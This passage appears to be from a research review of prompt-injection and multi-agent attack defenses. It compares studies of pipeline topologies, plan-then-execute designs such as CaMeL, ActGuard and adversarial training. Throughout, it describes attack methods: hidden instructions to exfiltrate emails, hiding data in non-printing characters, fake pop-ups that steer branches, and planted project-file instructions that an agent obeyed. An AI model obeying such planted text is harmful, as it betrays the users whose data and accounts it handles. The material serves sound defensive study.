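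RETA, which He and colleagues developed, did equally well against both kinds of attack. Before each action, the model considers whether the action follows from the user's request. The attacker can rewrite the planted text but not this request. The result is uncertain because there were few adaptive cases, but it suggests that a fixed defense can survive adaptation if its check relies on something the attacker can't control.

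These results suggest that the validator in the Eiffel Tower pipeline could be a weak point. If it accepts pages because they look official, an attacker can keep improving a false page's appearance. A rule that accepts figures only from the operator's own web address would be just as fixed but harder to get around, because the attacker would have to take over that address.

### Attacks on a ten-agent pipeline

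Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, provide what looks like the most direct evidence that pipelines are vulnerable because of their structure. Their pipeline has ten agents in five layers. An orchestrator receives the task and a planner divides it up. Two researchers, an analyst and a coder do the work, a reviewer and a critic check it, and a summarizer and a validator produce the final answer. The researchers ran this pipeline with GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, and tried four classes of attack, each in three increasingly strong versions:

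| Attack | Counted as a success if | Success rate across models |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions planted in retrieved pages | The content passes at least two handoffs without being flagged | 0.61–0.72 |
| False plans or review verdicts | The orchestrator accepts them without verification | 0.79–0.83 |
| False signals that the work is complete | The pipeline follows less than half of its plan | 0.81–0.86 |
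| Impostor agents | Later agents accept and forward their output | 0.76–0.78 |

The pipeline was right 80% of the time without an attack and much less often under attack. It rarely recovered after an attack had succeeded, so the reviewer, the critic and the validator were evidently poor safeguards. The highest recovery rate was 0.22, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 against impostor agents. The rate was below 0.10 with every model for planted instructions and false completion signals.

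Bappy and colleagues report 1,080 attack runs and 90 runs without an attack. They also say they used 20 tasks, which would give only 720 attack runs (20 tasks × 3 versions × 4 attacks × 3 models). Both reported totals would fit 30 tasks.

Planted instructions had the lowest reported success rate and false completion signals had the highest, although the paper calls planted instructions the most effective attack. Accuracy fell most under planted instructions, so they may have done the most damage when they worked. The success rates are hard to compare because the paper defines success differently for each class of attack.

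Their main conclusion is that the architecture is responsible and the choice of model makes only a marginal difference. As evidence, they report that success rates differed by at most 0.07 between models and by 0.25 between types of attack. The 0.07 figure doesn't match the range they give for planted instructions, 0.61 to 0.72, which spans 0.11.

Even with the correct figure, the comparison couldn't support the conclusion. The experiments varied the model and kept the pipeline the same, so they could measure the model's effect but not the pipeline's. Comparing the four types of attack doesn't show the effect of architecture either, because all four targeted the same one. Showing that missing checks cause the failures would require adding those checks and repeating the attacks.

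They also offer a formal argument. Let Bₖ(m, e) be 1 if message m, sent along connection e, satisfies the rule that attack k tries to break, and 0 if it doesn't. For a pipeline G and a model M, they write the probability that attack k succeeds as

S(G, M, k) = Pr[Bₖ(m, e) = 0]

The probability depends on M even though the right-hand side doesn't mention it, so they are wrong to infer that changing the model cannot change the result. The model writes most of the messages, and a model that ignores a planted instruction writes a different message from one that obeys it. In the experiment itself, Claude Sonnet 4.5 held up best under every type of attack and GPT-5-mini worst.

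The evidence from earlier failures is also indirect. Bappy and colleagues derived their four classes of attack from 147 recorded runs on GAIA and SWE-bench, none of which involved an attacker. In one run, an agent falsely claimed to have done a search. Such accidents can suggest possible weaknesses, but they don't show that an attacker could cause such failures.

### Early termination when code enforces the order

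The attack with the highest success rate depends on the order of stages not being enforced by code, and many static pipelines do enforce it. In the pipeline that Bappy and colleagues describe, the plan is only text in a model's context. If the planner reports that the task is already complete, the orchestrator may accept the report and skip the remaining stages.

In the Eiffel Tower pipeline, a script calls the stages. If a web page caused the validator to return "task complete, skip the summary", the script would pass those words to the summarizer as if they were a finding. The final answer might be nonsense, but the summarizer would still run. An attacker therefore can't force early termination this way if code enforces the order of the stages and no branch lets a model end the run.

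Bappy and colleagues recommend enforcing the plan, which would make their pipeline's control flow more rigid. Enforcement would prevent an attacker from skipping stages but would leave the content of the handoffs exposed. An attacker could still make a stage useless, for example by getting the validator to approve everything. And if the designer lets the validator end the run early, an attacker could use that branch to skip stages again.

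### Architectures under attack

In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested 13 architectures on tasks that involved using a web browser, writing code or operating a desktop computer. The attacker was a malicious user who made a fixed set of harmful requests, so the tests covered neither prompt injection nor adaptive attacks.

In a star, an orchestrator gives instructions to specialized agents and collects their results. In a chain, the agents work in a fixed order, each receiving the previous agent's output, which makes it the closest to a static pipeline. In a mesh, the agents communicate directly with one another. With GPT-4o, the systems completed these shares of the harmful requests:

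| Design | Browser | Code | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Star | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

The desktop results come from only 44 requests, so the gap between 4.5% and 15.9% is just five cases. The other two differences are more substantial. The chain was the riskiest design for code, and the star was the riskiest for browsing.

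Hagag and colleagues attribute the chain's result to its order of design, coding, review and testing, which makes a harmful request look like an ordinary specification to the later agents. A single agent refused 84.4% of the harmful coding requests at the planning stage, while the chain refused 8.1%. The star has a similar problem in browser tasks, where each specialist receives a small instruction that seems harmless by itself. The mesh agents could see the whole task and refused more often.

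How the work was divided mattered as much as the topology. In the browser, a star with one worker under its orchestrator completed 5% of the harmful requests, half as many as a single agent. A star with two specialists completed 38%. It also did slightly better than a single agent on ordinary tasks (95.2% against 92.9%), so a designer who tested only for usefulness would have preferred the more dangerous system.

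Sharing more information didn't reliably help. Bu and colleagues found that later stages repaired many accidental errors when they could see the original problem. But when Hagag and colleagues gave every agent the full history, completion of harmful coding requests rose from 17.5% to 23.8% in the star and fell from 20.6% to 15.0% in the mesh.

The model made a large difference. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser requests under any division of roles, and none of the coding ones. Qwen3-VL rose from 9% as a single agent to 40% with two specialists. This conflicts with Bappy and colleagues' claim that the model hardly matters, although the two studies tested different threats. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests from users, but that training may do less to make an agent doubt a false report from another agent.

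Chataigner and colleagues tested the effect of false reports more directly. Their agents predicted people's incomes, whether offenders would reoffend, and whether patients would return to hospital. The researchers arranged five agents in different topologies, replaced an agent's answer with a biased one, and counted how many later decisions changed.

False answers affected chains and cycles most. With Qwen3-8B, replacing the first answer in a chain with a false one changed about 25% of the second agent's decisions. In a fully connected group, where every agent saw all the others' answers, replacing one to three of the five answers had little effect, and replacing four changed about 12% of later decisions on average. In a star, which has one central agent and four outer ones, the position of the false answer mattered more than the number of false answers. Replacing the central agent's first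 answer changed about 27% of the other agents' decisions, while replacing the answers of one to three outer agents hardly affected the final result. A random fault would usually hit an outer agent, whereas an attacker would target the central one.

All five topologies in this experiment fix in advance who answers when, but some are much more robust than others. The fully connected group had an advantage because every agent made a decision before seeing the others' answers. The cycle, which sends the last answer back to the first agent for a final decision, also reduced the effect of a false answer compared with the chain, so even a fixed loop can help. But every agent in the experiment did the same job with the same information, whereas later stages in a pipeline of specialists may be unable to check what they receive.

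Neither study let the attacker adapt to the topology. In *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) found that their attack succeeded much more often in all three topologies tested when the attacker accounted for message routing. Results from fixed attacks may therefore understate the risk from an attacker who has studied the topology.

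## Fixed control flow as a protection against injected instructions

A fixed workflow is easier for an attacker to study, but it can limit what an attack achieves. If a system settles its sequence of actions before it reads any untrusted data, nothing in that data can add an action or change the order. Security researchers call this design plan-then-execute. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) bases it on the more general principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input should be unable to trigger a harmful action.

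### One request with and without a settled plan

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize a supplier's report and email the summary to a colleague, Dana. The report contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's last ten emails to an outside address.

Many agents choose each action after seeing the result of the last. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ActGuard*, write this choice as

aₜ ~ π(· | q, Hₜ)

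where π is the model, q is the user's request, and Hₜ is the record of earlier actions and their results. Once the assistant opens the report, the hidden line is part of Hₜ. If the model obeys it, the assistant searches the inbox and sends the ten emails to the attacker. It may then send Dana an ordinary summary, so that nobody notices.

With a settled plan, a model that has seen only the request writes three steps:

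1. Open the supplier's report.
2. Have a model without tools summarize it.
3. Email the result to Dana.

Ordinary code then carries out these steps. In the same notation, the sequence of tools is

(f₁, …, fₙ) = planner(q)

and Hₜ no longer appears. The hidden line still reaches the model that writes the summary, but that model can't open the inbox, and no step in the plan does so. Adaptive adversaries beat many filters by rewording their attacks, but no rewording of the report can add a fourth step.

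This works only because code, not the assistant, enforces the order.

### How CaMeL controls actions and values

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. It never reads the untrusted data.
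2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the plan and calls the tools.
3. When the plan needs information from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and returns a value in a set format, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter stores the value with labels called capabilities, which record where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that inspects the call and its labels and then allows or refuses it.

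The labels matter when the attacker doesn't need a new action. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send the summary to the address on the report's last page. An attacker who replaces that address receives the summary, although the plan runs as written. CaMeL labels the address as coming from the report, so a policy that accepts only recipients named by the user would block the email, even if the address were genuine.

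*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use simulated email, banking and travel tools. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) puts CaMeL's task completion at 67% and attributes many of the failures to policies that treat all untrusted data as equally risky.

A complete plan also allows checks before anything happens. Nikolaou and colleagues extended CaMeL with a program that converts the plan into a finite-state machine, a map of every state the plan could reach. It then tests rules that cover the whole run, such as

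Always(isolated(host) ⇒ approved(host))

which means that the system never cuts a computer off from the network without approval. If some path breaks the rule, the program returns that path to the privileged model, which can add the missing step. CaMeL's own policies would catch the problem only when the plan reached the forbidden call, perhaps after a long investigation. The check may reject some safe plans, because it treats a loop as if it could run any number of times.

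### Six patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs of this kind. All of them deliberately give up the ability to do arbitrary tasks.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | A model picks from a list of prepared actions and never reads the results | The choice of action, if the attacker controls the request |
| Plan-then-execute | A model lists the tool calls before any untrusted data arrives | The inputs to those calls |
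| Map-reduce | Separate models without tools each examine one document, and a final step combines their restricted answers | The answer about the attacker's own document |
| Dual LLM | A privileged model handles untrusted text only as named variables, while a quarantined model reads it | The contents of the variables |
| Code-then-execute | A model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models, as in CaMeL | The values in the program |
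| Context minimization | The system turns the user's prompt into a query, then deletes the prompt | The query |

Context minimization is a defense against malicious users. For example, a customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add an instruction to offer a huge discount. By the time the model writes its reply, the instruction is no longer in its context.

Map-reduce would improve the Eiffel Tower pipeline. Its validator reads all three pages in one call, so an instruction planted in the page about Las Vegas could affect the verdict on the operator's page. With a separate call for each page, the instruction could affect only the verdict on the Las Vegas page. The final step would still have to restrict what those calls return, for example to a number and a yes or no.

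### When the order has to be fixed

CaMeL writes a new plan for every request, so it is a dynamic workflow by Yue and colleagues' definition. The protection comes from keeping the plan fixed after untrusted data arrives, so the workflow doesn't have to be fixed at design time. A script that Claude Code writes for a single task can have the same protection if the model writes it before reading anything untrusted and nothing changes it during the run.

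A static pipeline has this protection automatically if its stages can't choose actions. The Eiffel Tower script runs its stages in an order fixed before it reads any web page, and its validator has no tools. But if the designer replaces the search with an open-ended agent that can also send emails, a planted instruction could make that agent send one. The workflow would lose its protection while remaining static, so whether a workflow is static is a poor guide to whether it resists injected instructions.

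This also answers part of Li and Zhu's criticism. They treat the inability to change course as a weakness wherever deception is normal, but a lie can redirect an agent that is able to change course based on what it reads.

### What remains exposed

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) counts an injection as successful in a plan-then-execute system if it causes a call outside the plan or corrupts a value that the plan uses. A fixed plan prevents only the unplanned calls.

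The most obvious remaining problem is false content. The hidden line in the supplier's report could make the summary describe a loss as a profit, and the plan would send that summary to Dana. An injected instruction could also do more damage if a permitted step is broad. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that may search a user's mail and write a reply. A planted instruction could make the assistant search for confidential information and hide what it finds in the reply, in non-printing characters. In another example, an assistant that may only find and move files could move private ones to a public drive. A plan that fixes the order of tools but leaves their inputs open therefore gives less protection than it appears to.

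An attacker can also supply a wrong value for a permitted action. *SPA* (2026) gives the example of a bank transfer that follows the user's plan but goes to the attacker's account. Policies like CaMeL's can catch this, but they are hard to write well. According to *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL's policy for sending money on AgentDojo requires the recipient to come from the user. If the user says "pay Joe back for the flowers" and the assistant looks up the price online, a false page could raise the amount, which the policy doesn't restrict. The policy would also block an honest request to pay an emailed bill if the recipient appears only in the email.

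The third weakness is a branch whose condition depends on untrusted data. Suppose the plan says to also send a report to the finance department if it shows a loss. Whoever writes the report then controls whether finance receives it. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering. They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The planner can't see the screen, so it has to prepare for whatever might appear. Its plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo. One such branch closes cookie pop-ups. If an attacker draws a fake pop-up inside an advertisement, the agent follows its plan, clicks on it and lands on the attacker's website.

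*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of these attacks. The attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent and 89.5% of the time against one with a fixed plan and two models. The plan hardly helped because most of these attacks add no instructions. In nine cases the attacker tried to add an action outside the plan, which a fixed plan should make impossible, but 89% of those attacks succeeded against the two-model agent. This is probably because the plan permits a click, but the page determines whether that click opens a tab or confirms a payment.

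The COBRA system gives each branch limits before the run begins, such as which websites it may contact and which values it may submit. Ordinary code checks every outgoing request against these limits. This reduced successful attacks to 0% and kept 97% of the two-model agent's performance on ordinary tasks. However, the benchmark counts an attack as successful when the harmful action breaks the limits in force, which is exactly what COBRA is designed to block. The result therefore shows that the enforcement works, but is weaker evidence that the limits are the right ones. An attacker can still choose which of two branches runs if both stay within their limits.

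All these designs also depend on the request being trustworthy. If a user pastes text from an attacker's website into the request, the planner reads it as an instruction. Attackers can also inject instructions through tool descriptions, which planners read when choosing tools.

### The objection that isolated plans break

Xiang and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, argued in March 2026 that a plan isolated from everything the system reads will often fail even without an attacker. This applies the argument from brittleness to security.

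In one example, a user asks an agent to fetch last week's sales from a billing service and plot the trend. The plan calls an address that the service has since retired, which returns the error "410 Gone". An agent with an isolated plan can only repeat the failed call, whereas a useful agent would look up the new address in the documentation and adjust to the new data format.

In the other, a user asks a coding agent to run a set of tests and fix any that fail. The agent might find in the log a simple counting mistake or a timing problem that requires restructuring the program, and each fix can change what fails next, so only the general steps are easy to list in advance.

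A designer could add a branch to the billing plan to handle a retired address, but Xiang and colleagues argue that nobody can list every error in advance and that branches give injected instructions a way to steer the plan. They propose letting the system revise its plan and permissions during the run, with a second model approving each change. That model would read only a structured description of the change, not the raw text that prompted it, so that it is harder to deceive. They accept that this gives up a complete guarantee, and aim to stop simple attacks and make others harder to carry out.

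Their paper reports no experiment and is about general-purpose agents, not workflows with a predefined job. The objection is weaker for narrower systems. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it very unlikely that an email assistant's choice of actions should depend on untrusted data, so fixing its plan in advance would make it only slightly less useful. The debugging example is much harder to dismiss, because the task centers on reading the log.

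Benchmarks have also made fixed plans look better than they are. *AgentDyn* (2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need any planning during the run, so a defense can do well there by always following its original plan. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed 41 defenses and found that 34 could not handle tasks in which the user leaves decisions to something the agent reads, such as a configuration file.

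However, strict designs can let an agent act securely with less human oversight, an advantage that completion rates don't measure. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) measures the share of consequential actions that an agent can take securely without human approval. An agent with no enforced limits may finish more tasks, but only if someone checks its actions or accepts the risk.

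### Replanning from restricted error messages

*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes Baya, a web agent that allows some replanning without letting the planner read untrusted text. Baya writes a complete Python program for each request and tests it on simulated responses. A separate process then runs the program on the real website. If the program fails, the planner receives it with a restricted error message and can try again up to three times. The message may report that a field called "quantity" is missing, but it can't include reviews, usernames or anything else from the site's content.

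On 581 web tasks, Baya completed 77.8%, averaged over three models. Two agents that chose each action as they went completed 66.7% with the same programming interface and 55.1% with only a browser. In a separate security test, planted instructions affected the behavior of these two agents in 16.2% and 25.5% of cases, respectively, and never affected Baya's. Those percentages overstate the danger, because the attacker achieved the final goal in only about two of roughly 500 runs of the two agents.

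The higher completion rate is also not very general. Baya led the better of the two ordinary agents by 22.9 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but by only 2.4 with GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers prepared the interface for each website by hand. Baya took 327 seconds per task, compared with 87 for the ordinary agent with the same interface, and cost about twice as much. The most important limitation is that an earlier analysis of the benchmark found no tasks that require a plan based on untrusted content. Baya's results therefore show that an agent can settle its plan in advance without performing worse on suitable tasks, but they don't cover tasks like the debugging example.

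Baya could handle the retired billing address if its catalog of permitted operations already included the new one, since "410 Gone" is the kind of message its planner may read. If the new address was missing, replanning couldn't add it. The restricted messages would be a bigger problem for the debugging agent, because they would leave out the log it needs. Chow and colleagues suggest that in such cases Baya should return to the user for a new request, which keeps the plan secure but interrupts the user.

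### Using a plan as a reference

A system can also let the agent act freely and use a plan only to detect suspicious actions. In Gong and Deng's *PlanGuard* (2026), a planner that sees only the user's request lists the expected calls, and the system checks each of the agent's calls against the list. Requiring an exact match wrongly blocked 27% of legitimate cases in one set of tests and 38% in another, sometimes because of trivial differences such as "last_week" and "lastweek". When a second model judged whether such differences mattered, the overall false-alarm rate fell to 1.49%, and no attacks succeeded. But the system still blocks any tool missing from the list, so it doesn't solve the problem that Xiang and colleagues raise.

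ActGuard, presented by Wang, Gu and colleagues in September 2026, plans only one step ahead. Along with each action, the agent predicts one to three tools that it might use next. If the agent then picks a different tool, ActGuard investigates instead of immediately blocking it. It hides passages of outside text one at a time and measures how much each affects the model's preference for the unexpected tool. Another model inspects the passages with the largest effect. If that model finds a planted instruction, ActGuard removes the passage and has the agent choose again. ActGuard also traces where the action's inputs came from, even when the agent predicted the tool.

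The researchers tested this on AgentDyn, which has longer tasks than AgentDojo and includes legitimate instructions from third parties. DRIFT, another system in the comparison, starts with a plan but lets a model approve changes to it:

| Defense | User's task completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.4% | 51.1% | 54 |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 212 |
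| DRIFT | 19.1% | 3.6% | 237 |
| ActGuard | 47.5% | 2.1% | 106 |

CaMeL's perfect security is of no use here because it completed none of the tasks. This result strongly supports the objection to isolated plans, although some of the failures may come from CaMeL's difficulty in writing code that its interpreter accepts.

Wang, Gu and colleagues also report that, without an attack, one-step predictions were reliable 59% to 72% of the time, depending on the model, while complete plans matched what the agent did only 10% to 16% of the time. Complete plans may still be just as accurate at each step. If each prediction is right 66% of the time, independently of the others, a five-step plan will be entirely right only about 12% of the time.

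ActGuard doesn't guarantee protection, because its predictions depend on the same history that an attacker can contaminate. Planted text might therefore make a harmful tool look expected. In that case the check on inputs is the main safeguard, and without it the success rate of attacks on one group of tasks rose from 3.0% to 24.5%. Attacks didn't become more successful when the planted instruction was repeated many times or when a command to the inspecting model was added, but these are much weaker tests than the automated searches that Nasr and colleagues used to break other defenses.

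### Training the model to resist

If the model itself ignored planted instructions, it could read untrusted data and still revise its plan. In October 2026, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, reported progress toward this by changing a training method called Meta-SecAlign. The older method rewards a model for ignoring planted instructions but also keeps it close to the original, undefended model, even on contaminated inputs, where the original behaves badly. The new method aims for

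π(ideal)(· | contaminated input) = π(original)(· | clean input)

The model should respond to a contaminated document as the original model would respond to the same document without the planted text. The researchers also trained on much stronger attacks, which another model refined over as many as 240 attempts per example.

They tested the trained Qwen3.6-27B against an adaptive attack that could make 800 attempts on each of 80 AgentDojo cases. The attack succeeded in 8.8% of cases, compared with 78.8% for Meta-SecAlign and 81.3% for the undefended model. On AgentDyn without attacks, the trained model completed 71.7% of tasks, the same as the undefended model. Fixed attacks on that benchmark never succeeded against the trained model, while 22.0% succeeded against the undefended one.

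These results show that a model can become much harder to attack without losing its ability to respond to what it reads. They are weaker evidence about replanning. In the researchers' example, the user asks the agent to check the rating of some shoes and buy a different pair if it is below 4.0, which a fixed plan with one branch could also do.

Unlike a settled plan, the training can also protect the content of a permitted step. If CaMeL's quarantined model had this training, the hidden line in the supplier's report would be less likely to distort the summary. Chen and colleagues recommend combining such defenses, and don't consider prompt injection solved. Many of the attacks that still succeed present the attacker's action as a necessary part of the job. In one case, a user asked the model to repair a Python installation, and an attacker had written in a project file that the tests also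 required a new program with weak cryptography. The model made the repair, then wrote the program and ran it. A settled plan would have had no step for that program, but a repair of this kind is hard to plan before reading the project's files.
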